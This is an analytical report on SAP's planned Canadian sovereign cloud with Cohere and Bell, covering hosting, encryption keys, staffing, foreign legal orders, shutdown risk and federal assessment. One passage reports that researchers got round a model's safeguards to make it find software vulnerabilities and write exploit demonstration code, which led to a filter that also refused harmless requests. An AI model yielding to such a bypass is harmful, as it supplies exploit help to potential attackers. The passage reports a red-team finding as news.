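Microsoft may well host the service too. *Modernize with SAP RISE on the Microsoft Cloud Government Edition*, by MacKay and Cole of Microsoft Canada, lists "SAP/RISE on Azure" under the heading of federal assessment. RISE is SAP's ordinary package for moving an ERP system to the cloud, so this does not show that the sovereign version runs on Azure. SAP's *Software-Development Operations* job listing, for a role presenting the sovereign cloud to customers, mentions AWS, Azure, Google's cloud and "SCI", presumably SAP Cloud Infrastructure. A buyer may be able to settle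 the question by requesting the federal assessment summary through SAP's Trust Center.

Whichever company it is, it is almost certainly American. That would still fit SAP's description of "fully in-country infrastructure", because American companies run data centres in Canada (Microsoft's slides show two Canadian regions). Three US firms already take around 85 percent of Canadian spending on cloud infrastructure, according to RBC's *Sovereign AI* (2026).

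### The memorandum with Bell

Bell Canada could offer an alternative to an American host. On 10 February 2026, the day SAP and Cohere announced their plan, Bell (2026) announced a memorandum of understanding with SAP Canada. Bell would supply the network, computing and buildings through Bell AI Fabric, its network of AI data centres. SAP would supply On-Site and an operations team in Canada.

Bell wrote that SAP Canada "is also integrating" Cohere's platform into its sovereign cloud, whereas SAP (2026) wrote only that it "plans to". In Bell's release, Cohere's chief financial officer, Francois Chadwick, said Cohere looked forward to collaborating with both companies. Cartt.ca's *Bell partners with SAP Canada on sovereign AI cloud solution* noted that Bell was already a Cohere partner. North could therefore plausibly run in a Bell data centre, although none of the three companies has committed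 to this.

A memorandum of understanding usually records what the parties intend to do before they have negotiated a full contract. To decide whether it is binding, a Canadian court would look at its wording and whether the parties meant to create legal obligations, not at its title. Often the confidentiality clauses are binding and the commercial plan is not. Bell did not say which terms of this memorandum are binding. If it is typical, either company could drop the plan without owing the other a finished service, and a ministry counting on the service would have no claim because it is not a party.

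Bell warned that there was "no assurance" that the expected benefits would be realised. Listed companies attach such warnings to most announcements of future plans, partly for legal protection, so this one is little guide to what Bell expects. Bell's stated assumptions are more informative, because they show that the plan depends on sufficient equipment, labour and capital, and on Canadian organisations wanting the service.

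By June the plan still had no launch date. In an article that month, SAP (2026) wrote that the alliance with Bell "would ensure" that critical systems stay under Canadian operational control and jurisdiction. SAP was urging Ottawa to favour such services in its purchasing, so it had good reason to mention a working installation if it had one.

Hosting On-Site in a Bell building would also give Bell the physical control that is the product's main selling point. SAP (2025) introduced On-Site as a way for customers to host SAP-managed equipment "within their own facilities", with the highest level of physical control. A Bell building could well be an improvement for a department whose own data centre is poor, but the department would rely on Bell to decide who may enter the room.

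### The suppliers, layer by layer

The table begins with the building and ends with the staff. A supplier's home country matters partly because the government there may be able to give the supplier orders.

| Layer | Hyperscaler option | Planned On-Site service with Bell |
|---|---|---|
| Building and power | Cloud company, not named (almost certainly US); power supplier not named | Bell (Canada); no site or power supplier named in the memorandum announcement |
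| Network | Cloud company inside its data centres; outside connection not specified | Bell (Canada) |
| Chips and servers | Cloud company supplies the servers; chip maker not named | SAP (Germany), Bell (Canada) or both; chip maker not named in the announcement |
| Cloud software | Cloud company's platform, with SAP BTP (Germany) on top | SAP Cloud Infrastructure and SAP BTP (Germany) |
| Business applications | SAP (Germany) | SAP (Germany) |
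| AI model and agents | Cohere (Canada), planned | Cohere (Canada), planned |
| Support staff | SAP Canada for SAP's systems; cloud company for its own | SAP Canada for SAP's systems; presumably Bell for the building and network |

SAP's and Bell's descriptions conflict on who supplies the servers. SAP normally supplies the hardware for On-Site, but Bell announced that it would supply "compute". They may intend to split the hardware, with SAP providing servers with a lot of ordinary memory for its database and Bell providing GPUs for Cohere's model. In that case, the invoice from the previous section would pass between machines with different owners each time an agent read it, and the customer would want to know who secures the connection.

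The chips are probably American in both options, since RBC estimates that Nvidia has about 80 to 90 percent of the market for advanced AI chips. Even the version with Bell would therefore combine a Canadian building, network and AI model with German business software and, very likely, American chips.

### Who holds the encryption keys

Encryption can reduce how much a customer has to trust the owner of the machines, because no one can read encrypted files without the key. SAP promises that "cryptographic controls" for the Canadian service always remain within Canadian jurisdiction. This suggests that the keys are in Canada, but the holder could be SAP Canada, the customer, or even an American cloud company with a key store in Montréal.

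SAP sells three arrangements in general, according to SAP's *Customer Managed Keys*:

- With the SAP-provided keystore, SAP stores the keys.
- With "bring your own key", the customer supplies a key, which SAP's key service then normally stores and uses.
- With "hold your own key", the key stays in the customer's own key manager. SAP's service sends each request to that system, which does the encryption or decryption itself. As Thales' *SAP Hold Your Own Key (HYOK) Resources* explains, SAP has no control over these keys.

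Customers get the most control by holding their own encryption keys. A ministry in a dispute with SAP could disable its key, and SAP would soon be unable to read the stored data. But disabling the key would also stop the ministry's own payroll, as could an accidental failure of its key manager. Some customers may reasonably prefer to let SAP manage the keys.

SAP has not said publicly which arrangement Canadian customers get, and it may depend on the product. According to SAP's documentation, its key management service is not generally available for every service on SAP BTP. Thales, which sells a key manager that works with SAP's, also warns that the connection does not cover all BTP applications. This could be a problem for the plan with Cohere, since SAP said it would integrate North on BTP in Europe.

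Customer-held keys also protect stored data much better than data in use. Command cannot interpret an encrypted invoice, so the software has to decrypt the text first and keep it in the server's memory while the model works. Some cloud companies sell machines that also encrypt memory, a technique called confidential computing. MacKay and Cole list it among Azure's features, but SAP has not said whether the Canadian service uses it.

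### What Canadian staffing prevents

According to SAP's *Raising the Bar*, everyone involved in operating and supporting the customer's environment is physically in Canada and employed by SAP Canada Inc. SAP also says it keeps the service's telemetry in Canada. Telemetry consists of the measurements and logs a system produces about itself, which can contain user names and other sensitive details.

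SAP's recruitment is consistent with this. Its *Software-Development Operations* listing, for an on-site job in Toronto with the sovereign cloud team, requires Canadian citizenship or at least five years of permanent residence, because whoever is hired must get a Canadian security clearance. SAP (2025) announced that SAP Canada has also registered with the federal Controlled Goods Program, which is mandatory for organisations that handle military goods or their technical data.

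If SAP keeps its promise, an SAP administrator in Germany or India cannot log in to a Canadian ministry's payroll system. In ordinary cloud support, by contrast, companies often pass an unsolved problem from one time zone to the next overnight. Anyone who misused their access to the payroll system would also be in Canada, where the police can reach them.

The promise cannot cover everyone who works on the service. When a hyperscaler hosts it, the hyperscaler's technicians replace broken disks and maintain the software underneath SAP's. In a Bell data centre, Bell's employees would presumably look after the building and network. "Customer environment" must therefore mean the part that SAP runs.

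It is less clear whether Cohere's engineers could support North, because SAP and Cohere have not said whether it counts as part of the customer environment. If it does, SAP Canada's own staff would have to support it, including when a model they did not build has a fault. If it does not, the staffing promise does not apply to the software that reads the customer's contracts and invoices. A buyer should find out which applies before signing.

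### What can still come from abroad

SAP Canada's operators rely on colleagues elsewhere. SAP's *Senior DevOps Engineering Specialist*, an advertisement for an engineer on the Canadian sovereign cloud team, lists collaboration with experts in different time zones and "global interactions with SAP entities". Neither requirement contradicts the staffing promise, since an engineer can ask for advice without sharing a login.

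Suppose a database fault stops a payroll run at night. The engineer on call in Toronto can collect the logs, but the developer who understands the fault may be in Germany. Before asking for help, the engineer could remove personal details from the logs or reproduce the fault with made-up employee data, but sharing a screen that shows real salaries would be much quicker. A contract should prohibit such screen sharing, or at least require SAP to record each occasion and tell the customer.

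The tools that SAP's operators use may also be shared with other countries. One SAP security certificate covers a single delivery organisation for government customers in Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom (SAP, 2026). This organisation builds "Shared Management Services" for administering, monitoring and automating SAP's products. Canada may have its own copy of these services, but if the countries share one installation, someone abroad could change a setting that affects Canadian systems without logging in to them.

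SAP NS2, SAP's US national-security subsidiary, has also announced a Canadian assessment of SAP's private-cloud ERP software as its own achievement. The announcement is undated and may describe an arrangement that SAP Canada has since taken over.

Software updates are probably the most important remaining way that data in the service could be affected from abroad. SAP develops its software in many countries, including Canada, and promises to add new functions to the sovereign cloud. An update runs with the same permissions as the program it replaces, so a faulty or malicious one could corrupt or copy data without any foreign employee logging in.

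SAP's answer is local control over what its staff install. The outline of a July 2026 webinar on sovereign cloud architecture lists local governance of updates, approval workflows and separation of responsibilities (SAP, 2026). Separation of responsibilities means, for example, that the person who prepares a change cannot also approve it. Canadian staff can check that an update came from SAP, run it on test data and watch for unexpected network connections. They cannot realistically read every line of a new ERP release, so a well-hidden flaw could get past them. Network isolation would then help, because malicious code that has copied a salary file still needs a way to send it out.

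### Cost, capacity and the speed of updates

SAP publishes no prices for either option, but its advertised pay gives some idea of why a sovereign service costs more. A week has 168 hours, so after holidays and sick leave it takes about five full-time employees to keep one post staffed around the clock. SAP advertised the Toronto engineering job at $102,400 to $174,000 a year, including the target bonus. Pay for one such post would therefore come to roughly $512,000 to $870,000 a year. The Canadian team can spread that cost only over Canadian customers, whereas an ordinary support team serves customers in many countries.

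SAP reports more than 180 sovereign cloud customers and more than 1,000 local delivery staff worldwide, or between five and six staff per customer. SAP as a whole has over 100,000 employees and over 400,000 customers, or about one employee for every four customers. The comparison exaggerates the difference because sovereign customers tend to be large organisations and many of SAP's other customers are small. But local staffing still takes a lot of people, and both Canadian options depend on it.

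The hyperscaler option is better for capacity. A tax agency that needs extra GPUs every spring could rent them for two months if the cloud company has some free in Canada. With On-Site, the agency can use only what SAP or its partner has installed. It would have to buy enough for the busiest week and leave some idle the rest of the year, or accept that agents will be slow in April. Bell could reduce the waste by sharing GPUs among several customers, but those customers would depend on software to keep their data apart.

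E3 Magazine reports that SAP customers who rent from American cloud companies dislike being locked in to those companies as well as to SAP, and that the costs are hard to predict. On-Site removes the dependence on the cloud company but not on SAP. According to the German consultancy in4MD Service's *SAP Sovereign Cloud On-Site*, all updates and security patches come through SAP and stop when a customer's contract ends, even if the customer houses the machines itself.

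SAP says sovereign customers always have the latest capabilities, but it gives no figures for how long an update takes to reach Canada. Its product lists suggest that whole applications can also take time to arrive. When the Canadian service launched in March 2025, SAP expected to add SuccessFactors, its staff-management software, and Fieldglass, its software for contract workers, within the year. Fieldglass later appeared on SAP's list of assessed Canadian products, but SuccessFactors did not. SAP said other products were already available in Canada and would be assessed during 2026, so SuccessFactors may already have been in use without an assessment. Updates may be even slower for On-Site, because SAP has to deliver and test them at each site instead of once for a whole region.

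It is also unclear whether any customer is running On-Site yet. SAP described it as "available globally" in September 2025, but the consultancy In4MD Service wrote that it was not yet available and would not be installed anywhere before the end of 2026. This is weak evidence, because In4MD Service sells advice on the subject and does not say where it got the date. But SAP did not show that anyone was using On-Site at the launch either. The customer it presented, the logistics company Toll Group, was using SAP's sovereign cloud, and SAP did not say that any of it was On-Site. "Available" may have meant only that customers could order it. A Canadian buyer could reasonably ask to see a working installation before buying.

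## When a foreign government could demand data or stop the service

A foreign government could order a supplier to hand over a Canadian customer's data, or make it switch off the service. These risks need different safeguards. A ministry that holds its own encryption keys has some protection against disclosure, but it can still lose its software overnight. If it has the AI model on its own servers, it could keep working after a cut-off, though a supplier's staff might still be able to read its files. SAP promised customers "absolute control" over their most sensitive data, which would require protection against both risks.

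### How a US order for data works

The CLOUD Act came out of a dispute over emails in Ireland. In 2013 US investigators in a drug case obtained a warrant for a Microsoft customer's account. Microsoft could open the emails from the United States, but it stored them in Dublin and argued that the warrant did not apply there. An appeals court agreed in 2016. Congress changed the law in March 2018, before the Supreme Court could rule, and the investigators obtained a new warrant, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act*.

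Under the new law, a provider must disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether inside or outside the United States. Storing an invoice in Ontario therefore doesn't by itself prevent its disclosure, but prosecutors must meet several other conditions. Suppose they want the Canadian agency's records. They suspect the company that sold the 400 air filters of billing public agencies in both countries for goods it never delivered.

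By law, the order must go to a business that lets people send and receive messages or that offers the public computer storage or processing over a network. Cloud storage companies qualify, but some online shops do not, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019). SAP's cloud business almost certainly qualifies.

A US court also needs jurisdiction over the company. According to *Application of the CLOUD Act to EU Entities* (Ramos, Maciejewski and Jongen, 2022), a legal memo for the Dutch government, US courts can have jurisdiction over American companies, foreign companies with a US office, and foreign companies with enough other US contacts. Courts consider factors such as whether a foreign company sells or advertises in the United States and whether its website blocks American visitors. They can hear any kind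 of case against a company that is essentially "at home" in the country. Otherwise, the case has to relate to what the company does there. A small Canadian host with a few American customers could argue that an Ontario agency's invoices have nothing to do with its US business.

The company must then have possession, custody or control of the records. The act does not define these words, but *Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control* (2020) tries to. The Justice Department refers to the official explanation of the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime, under which a company controls data held elsewhere if it can "freely control production of the data" from the country giving the order. In civil cases, some US courts ask whether a company has a legal right to get a document, and others ask whether it could get it in practice. The difference matters in a corporate group, where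 a subsidiary in Pennsylvania might persuade a sister company in Toronto to email it a file it has no right to demand.

Prosecutors normally need a warrant to get the contents of files. To get one, they must give an independent judge sworn evidence of probable cause and describe the data they want. The law does not allow bulk collection. Less sensitive information is easier to get. An administrative subpoena, which no judge has to approve, is enough for a subscriber's name, address and payment details.

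The Justice Department tells prosecutors to ask a business customer directly, where practical, before going to its cloud provider. In the filter case, they could demand the invoices from the supplier. They could also ask Canada for the agency's copies under the two countries' mutual legal assistance treaty, though that can take many months. They are most likely to seek an order against the cloud company if they suspect someone inside the agency and don't want that person to find out. SAP could tell the agency about the order unless a judge forbade it. Department policy generally limits such bans to one year.

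SAP would receive the order, so the agency would depend on SAP to fight it. The CLOUD Act gives providers a formal right to ask a court to cancel or change an order that conflicts with foreign law, but only when the foreign country has a data-sharing agreement with the United States. Canada has no such agreement, so SAP would have to rely on comity, the older principle that courts should respect other countries' laws. According to the Congressional Research Service, comity generally helps only a company that tried in good faith to avoid the conflict and would probably face severe penalties at home for obeying the US order.

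A Canadian law with serious penalties would therefore strengthen SAP's case. *From Sovereignty to Control* (2026), published by ITIF, a Washington think tank sceptical of strict sovereignty rules, recommends a "blocking statute" that would require providers to challenge or narrow foreign orders that do not align with Canadian law. Such a statute would not guarantee that a challenge succeeds. France has had one for decades, and US courts have often ordered companies to produce documents anyway.

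### What each supplier could have to hand over

SAP has a German parent, a New York stock listing and a large US business, including its national-security subsidiary SAP NS2. US courts clearly have jurisdiction over its American subsidiaries. Under the test Ramos and colleagues give, a foreign group with a US company escapes the act only if the US company lacks possession, custody or control of the foreign data. SAP's promise of Canadian staff therefore has some legal value, because SAP can argue that its American subsidiaries don't control the data if nobody there can log in to the Ontario agency's system or order SAP Canada to send a file.

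The parent company is the weaker point because it can presumably instruct its Canadian subsidiary. It is uncertain whether a US court would have jurisdiction over the parent in a case about Canadian records. Ramos and colleagues cite *Daimler AG v. Bauman* (2014), in which the Supreme Court stopped a suit in California against a German carmaker over events in Argentina, even though a subsidiary sold its cars in California. SAP's lawyers could use that ruling, but it came from a civil suit with almost no connection to the United States, and the filter investigation would have such a connection. SAP is probably exposed to such orders, though less so than an American cloud company.

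Cohere had headquarters in San Francisco as well as Toronto in 2023, so it is probably within reach of US courts too. The data it could hand over depends on how the customer runs North. In a private installation, Cohere does not hold the customer's data, and it may not count as a provider for that customer because it has supplied software rather than storage or processing. With Model Vault, Cohere manages the service that processes the prompts, so it would find it much harder to refuse a demand for data. It would also hold any log files that a customer had sent its engineers for troubleshooting.

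Bell's parent company, BCE, has a New York listing and bought the American internet provider Ziply Fiber in 2025, so Bell could still face American legal demands even though it is Canadian. If Bell only supplied a building and network for SAP's encrypted machines, it would have little that a prosecutor could read. If it also ran the GPUs for Cohere's model, its logs might be more useful to a prosecutor.

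Jennifer Pybus, a professor at York University, raised another concern about Bell, which uses chips from the American company Groq. She told the Canadian Press that US authorities can obtain any data an American business holds, according to CFJC Today's *Data stored in Canada can be subject to foreign courts* (2025). That is broadly right, but selling chips to Bell does not give Groq the data Bell processes on them. The concern would be justified if Groq operated the machines or had remote access to them.

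The legal basis for a foreign demand is clearest when the host is an American hyperscaler. US courts have jurisdiction over it, and Ramos and colleagues would treat an American parent as controlling its foreign subsidiary's data. Anton Carniaux, Microsoft's legal director in France, acknowledged to the French Senate that the company could have to hand over data wherever it was stored, according to National's *Canada's uncertain digital future*. The customer's protection therefore depends almost entirely on whether the hyperscaler can read the data.

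### European orders

A German supplier is subject to European law. Since 18 August 2026, the EU's e-Evidence Regulation has allowed authorities in one EU country to send a European Production Order directly to a provider in another. The order applies wherever the provider stores the data (Fekete and Salloum, 2025, *Data sovereignty in light of the CLOUD Act*). If the order is for the contents of files, a judge has to approve it, and the crime must usually carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. The provider normally has ten days to comply, or eight hours in an emergency, and can be fined up to 2 percent of its worldwide turnover if it does not.

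SAP is a natural recipient for such orders, but the regulation limits them in two ways. Investigators should normally go to the organisation that decides how the data is used, here SAP's customer. They can go to the cloud company instead if they can't identify that organisation or if contacting it could harm the investigation. And when a provider hosts data for a public authority, only the country where that authority is located can issue the order. On a plain reading, no EU country could use this route to get a Canadian ministry's files from SAP. A Canadian bank would not have the same protection, although SAP could argue that the regulation does not cover a service it sells only in Canada.

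SAP could also object that an order would force it to break Canadian law, and a court in the country that issued the order would then review the conflict. This objection does not require an agreement with Canada, unlike the formal motion in the CLOUD Act.

European orders for data may also apply to the other suppliers. The large American cloud companies sell services in Europe, and Cohere would gain a substantial German business if regulators approve its merger with Aleph Alpha. Bell would be harder to compel unless it offers relevant services in Europe. As with US orders, Cohere could hand over little data from a private installation.

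German investigators can demand data from SAP's head office without using the EU regulation. The Budapest Convention requires member countries to have laws that let authorities order companies on their territory to produce data the companies control, with no exception for data stored abroad. Canada uses the same principle. Fekete and Salloum cite two Canadian cases from 2022 on orders against foreign companies, and note that Canadian courts have compelled companies with only a virtual presence in Canada to produce data held elsewhere. Ottawa would therefore struggle to object to the principle itself, though it can reasonably object to how another country applies it.

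### The talks between Canada and the United States

Canada and the United States began formal talks on a CLOUD Act agreement in 2022 but have not reached one, according to a 2026 Lawfare article in favour of an agreement. Citizen Lab's *Trump Wants to Tap Your Phone. Ottawa Might Let Him* (2026) described the talks in May as taking place behind closed doors. There is no public draft.

An agreement would let each government send certain orders directly to providers in the other country without breaking that country's law. The effects on SAP's customers would be mixed, because SAP would gain a formal right to challenge US orders, but Canada would have removed some of the legal conflicts on which a challenge depends. The Justice Department acknowledges that Canada could also negotiate a ban on using the agreement to target its residents. The United States would keep its existing powers outside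 the agreement.

BSIA (2026), a report from the Balsillie School of International Affairs in Ontario, calls for Canada to suspend the talks. It argues that US authorities could obtain Canadian data under standards that would be unconstitutional in Canada. That claim is easier to defend for subscriber details, which US investigators can get without a judge's approval, than for the contents of files, which normally require a warrant under US law.

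The report also cites more than 20,000 requests that Britain made to US providers in two years under its own agreement, overwhelmingly for live interception. This shows that a government may use such an agreement heavily. We can't estimate from it how often the United States would request a Canadian ministry's files, because the British requests went in the other direction and most were not for stored data.

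Bill C-22, the Canadian government's Lawful Access Act, passed third reading in the House of Commons on 18 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. In Policy Options (2026), critics warned that it might open the way for US law enforcement to get personal data stored in Canada, even from Canadian companies. Citizen Lab also sees the bill as a step towards an agreement. By contrast, Lawfare's article argues that other powers in the bill could prevent an agreement because they might weaken the security of providers' systems. Both sides may be partly right, since they mostly discuss different parts of the bill.

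### The Treasury Board's condition for full control

The 2025 Treasury Board paper warned against relying on Canadian storage or a Canadian supplier alone. According to CFJC Today, it also said Ottawa can keep full legal control of its data either by delivering the service itself or by using suppliers that operate completely under Canadian jurisdiction.

Fekete and Salloum conclude that a fully sovereign public cloud would have to come from a company that is headquartered and controlled in Canada and has no meaningful presence elsewhere. They doubt that such a company could be viable, because it would lack the money and experience that its competitors gain by selling worldwide. The planned SAP and Cohere service does not meet this condition. SAP is subject to German and EU law, and Cohere and Bell are Canadian but do business abroad. Ottawa wants Cohere to become a global company, and more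 foreign courts will have jurisdiction over it as it expands.

The traditional way of using SAP's software, in which a department runs it on its own servers with its own staff, may come closer to the condition than SAP's sovereign cloud does. SAP then supplies the program but has no customer data to disclose, unless the department sends it some during a support call. With On-Site, SAP's staff run the system even when it is in the department's own building.

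According to The Logic, the Treasury Board's paper described total digital autonomy as impossible in such an interconnected world. The Government of Canada had already accepted some legal risk in its 2018 white paper on public clouds, in return for newer technology and better security. It allowed departments to put data up to the Protected B level in a commercial cloud under certain conditions.

That paper also describes an arrangement somewhat like SAP's, a Microsoft cloud in Germany in which a German telecommunications company controlled access to the data. Canadian officials listed it as a possible safeguard but knew of no court that had tested it. Microsoft closed the service in 2021. SAP's version would probably be weaker in court because SAP Canada belongs to SAP, while the German company was independent of Microsoft.

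### How likely disclosure is

Fekete and Salloum, lawyers at the Canadian firm Osler, think the concern about disclosure is exaggerated. In October 2025 they wrote that there was no documented case of a foreign government getting Canadian enterprises' data from a cloud service. Large cloud companies' transparency reports show very few disclosures of business customers' content from outside the United States. British Columbia once required public bodies to keep personal information in Canada, with few exceptions, but it removed the strictest parts of its rules in 2021 so that public bodies could use modern tools.

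This is good evidence that ordinary criminal investigations rarely lead to such disclosures. A US prosecutor has little use for an Ontario ministry's payroll, and often has an easier way to get the few records the case requires. But the evidence is incomplete, because the transparency reports do not usually give figures for data stored in Canada and a court can forbid a provider from telling its customer about an order.

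The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) can also require a company to turn over data it controls to intelligence agencies without Canada being told. The Canadian government's 2018 white paper calls FISA the primary risk to the country's data sovereignty. The artificial intelligence minister, Evan Solomon, said in 2025 that US access needs a judicial warrant for "a very specific kind of data, one time". That reasonably describes a criminal warrant but leaves out FISA. However, the white paper notes that Canada and the United States already share intelligence, which gives American agencies another way to get some of the same information.

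The chance that an ordinary invoice would be disclosed is probably very low. A file on a trade negotiation with Washington would interest US intelligence much more, so a cautious department should treat it differently even though the same law covers both.

### Encryption and what the model reads

Encryption can make a legal order much less useful, because if an agency holds its own keys, SAP may have only unreadable files to hand over. The CLOUD Act does not require a provider to be able to decrypt data. Ramos and colleagues argue that if a provider lacks the keys, prosecutors may have trouble showing that it has possession or control of the data. The Canadian government reached a similar conclusion in 2018, when it planned to require that it alone control the keys for protected data in the cloud.

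But an agent cannot work with encrypted files. The system has to decrypt a contract so that Embed can index it, and again each time Command reads a passage from it. The 2018 white paper, describing cloud applications in general, calls the decrypted data an "unencrypted snapshot" that exists until the system overwrites it.

AI causes stored documents to be decrypted more often. Without an agent, an old contract might stay unopened and encrypted for three years. An agent that searches the archive whenever an invoice is disputed could open the contract several times a day, giving someone with access to the running system many more chances to copy it unencrypted.

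US law treats live interception separately from access to stored data, so a warrant for stored data does not automatically let prosecutors record text as it passes through memory. The bigger legal risk is probably the copies the system keeps. North may store conversations and agents' memories, and its logs may contain whole prompts. The search index contains numerical versions of the documents, which can sometimes be used to reconstruct much of the text. A customer's own encryption key would have to cover all of these copies, but SAP's customer-held keys do not yet cover every service on its platform.

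Holding the key outside SAP's systems also lets the agency see requests to use it. Ten thousand decryption requests at three in the morning would normally be a reason to investigate, but they might look like ordinary traffic if AI agents are working through the night.

Masking and confidential computing could also help. With masking, the agency would replace names and account numbers with codes before the model reads a document. This works well for invoices, where the agent mainly needs quantities and prices, but badly for a letter whose meaning depends on who wrote it. Confidential computing, which encrypts memory, would help keep the text from a hyperscaler, but not from the SAP and Cohere software that has to read it.

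SAP cannot truthfully offer "absolute control" over disclosure if its own staff run a system that reads the data. With Canadian operators, encryption keys held by the customer and few stored copies, it could offer fairly strong control, which would be enough for many customers.

### The June 2026 shutdown

A US government order in June 2026 made the risk of losing a service easier to imagine. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

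The order was an export control directive from the Commerce Department. US export law can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, even if that person is in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available. The directive was the first known use of US export controls for this purpose, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

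The government acted because of a report by Amazon researchers who found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They prompted the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) disputes how serious this was. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration. This is Anthropic's account, and the directive did not give specific details of the government's concern.

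On 26 June the government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. Users of Fable 5 on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds had to wait for Anthropic to re-enable it there. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

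Fable 5 returned with a new filter, which Anthropic had trained to block the reported technique. It did so more than 99 percent of the time but also stopped more harmless coding requests, which then went to an older model. Anthropic also committed to giving the government expanded early access to some future models and to sharing information about misuse. The Commerce Department dropped the controls after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

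SAP Canada used the shutdown to argue for its own approach. In its June article on Canada's AI strategy, SAP wrote that the world had "learned this lesson" about platforms that a foreign government can restrict. The argument was reasonable, but SAP's own Joule assistant would have the same weakness wherever it relies on Anthropic's Claude.

The damage was probably limited, because few organisations could have built much around models that were only three days old, and customers could switch to another Claude model. A similar order against a model that had been processing a tax agency's files for two years would be far more disruptive. Canadian users lost access because of a dispute between an American company and its own government. The directive did not single out Canada, and good relations with Washington would not have protected Canadian users.

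### Whether a local Cohere model would have kept running

If a Canadian agency had been running Command A+ on its own servers in June, an order like this one would almost certainly not have stopped the model. Anthropic could turn off Fable 5 because it controlled access to the model, but Cohere cannot turn off a private installation that is cut off from outside networks. The model's open-source licence would also let the agency keep using its copy.

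The United States would also have had a weaker legal basis for an order because Cohere is a Canadian company. However, Cohere's American office and chips give the US government some influence. A US rule issued in January 2025 would have applied export controls to some powerful models developed abroad with American chips. The rule exempted models with openly published weights, and the government announced in May 2025 that it would rescind it. Still, the rule shows that US export law might sometimes apply to a model developed in Canada.

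The rest of the service would be less secure than the model. The table assumes that a foreign order would force a supplier to stop helping Canadian customers, but that Canadian staff could keep running what is already installed.

| What the customer depends on | Soon after the cut-off | If it continued for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Command A+ on local servers | Keeps running | Becomes outdated, with no new version from Cohere |
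| North | Keeps running if it needs no online licence check | No fixes, and the right to use it could end with the contract |
| SAP's business software, On-Site | Keeps running | No security patches or updates for new tax rules |
| GPUs in Canada | Keep running | Spare parts and extra capacity become hard to get |
| A hyperscaler's servers | Could stop at once, along with everything on them | The customer has to move to another host |

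The hyperscaler option is therefore much more vulnerable to a sudden loss of service. If the US government ordered a cloud company to suspend a Canadian ministry's account, using a model from Toronto would not prevent the interruption. Besides the model, the ministry would need a recent copy of its data stored elsewhere and machines to run the software. Such an order seems very unlikely, but the disruption could be serious enough to justify keeping a tested backup.

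With On-Site, the most serious dependency is probably SAP itself. Payroll software needs new tax rates and deduction rules every year. If SAP stopped sending updates in December, the ministry could still pay people in January, but somebody would have to enter the changes by hand or the deductions would be wrong. Security flaws would also accumulate. Disconnecting the system from outside networks would reduce the danger but make it harder to use.

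SAP stopped sales in Russia after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine and then announced that it would leave the market. Germany is an ally of Canada, so it seems very unlikely that Berlin would order SAP to leave Canada. But Canadian customers who depend on SAP's updates are relying on that alliance as well as on their contracts.

American chips already in a Canadian data centre would keep working if Washington tightened its export rules, but replacing failed machines or adding capacity could become harder. A customer could keep spare GPUs, though they are expensive and become outdated. An agency could also use the small version of Command A+, which needs only two H100s, and reserve it for urgent work.

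Contracts could deal with some of the other gaps. A customer could require North to work without contacting Cohere, and ask for the right to keep using its installed version if a government order interrupted support. SAP could agree to keep recent updates and recovery instructions in Canada. The customer should test the arrangement by disconnecting the system for a week, because a forgotten licence check or an outside login service could stop it from working.

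A local installation would therefore protect customers much better against a sudden shutdown, but only for as long as they could do without new software and parts, so even this arrangement would not give them "absolute control."

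## How governments assess and buy sovereign services

Once SAP had North working, federal officials would still have to rate the sensitivity of the information, get evidence about the cloud's security and formally accept the remaining risk before a department could use it. They would also need a contract through which to buy it. SAP has done much of this for its own products, but North is not on its published list of assessed products, and Ottawa's planned sovereign cloud purchase appears to exclude SAP.

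### From Protected B to an authorised system

A department first estimates the harm that would result if its information were disclosed (confidentiality), altered (integrity) or unavailable (availability). In a payroll system, this could be a leaked salary file, a changed bank account number or an outage on payday.

Such systems often get the rating "Protected B, medium integrity, medium availability" (PBMM). "Medium" means that a failure would probably cause a medium level of injury to interests other than the national interest. The "serious injury" in the definition of Protected B counts as medium on this scale. The Government of Canada's PBMM profile lists taxation, departmental finance, human resources and public service pay as suitable uses, but not defence, international affairs or federal-provincial affairs.

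A system that supports several activities takes the highest rating among them for each kind of harm. Suppose a department connects North to supplier records rated Protected A (the level below Protected B), with medium integrity and medium availability. If the department then lets the same agent search staff files rated Protected B, with medium integrity and low availability, the whole system becomes PBMM. Connecting an agent to every data source can therefore make it more expensive to secure, even if most of its work is harmless.

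The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (Cyber Centre) then helps departments judge the supplier, using three sets of security requirements. Cloud Low covers information up to Protected A. Cloud Medium (formerly PBMM) and Cloud High both cover information up to Protected B, but Cloud High is for systems where a loss of integrity or availability would do more damage.

For a service that most departments will use, outside assessors test the supplier's security and the Cyber Centre reviews their findings. The review matters because the supplier pays the assessors, which is normal in auditing but gives them a reason to please the supplier. For now, the assessors must hold accreditation from FedRAMP, the US government's cloud security programme, but the Cyber Centre is working on a Canadian scheme. If only one department wants a product, that department can lead the assessment using the Cyber Centre's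 materials and checkpoints. A trial of North in a single department might be assessed this way.

The Cyber Centre's report covers only the controls that the supplier is responsible for, so the department has to assess its own setup as well. The report doesn't authorise anyone to use the product, so a senior official then accepts the risk and authorises the system. The Government of Canada calls this an "inherent governmental responsibility", so SAP cannot do it for the customer. The department must keep monitoring the system after it is authorised.

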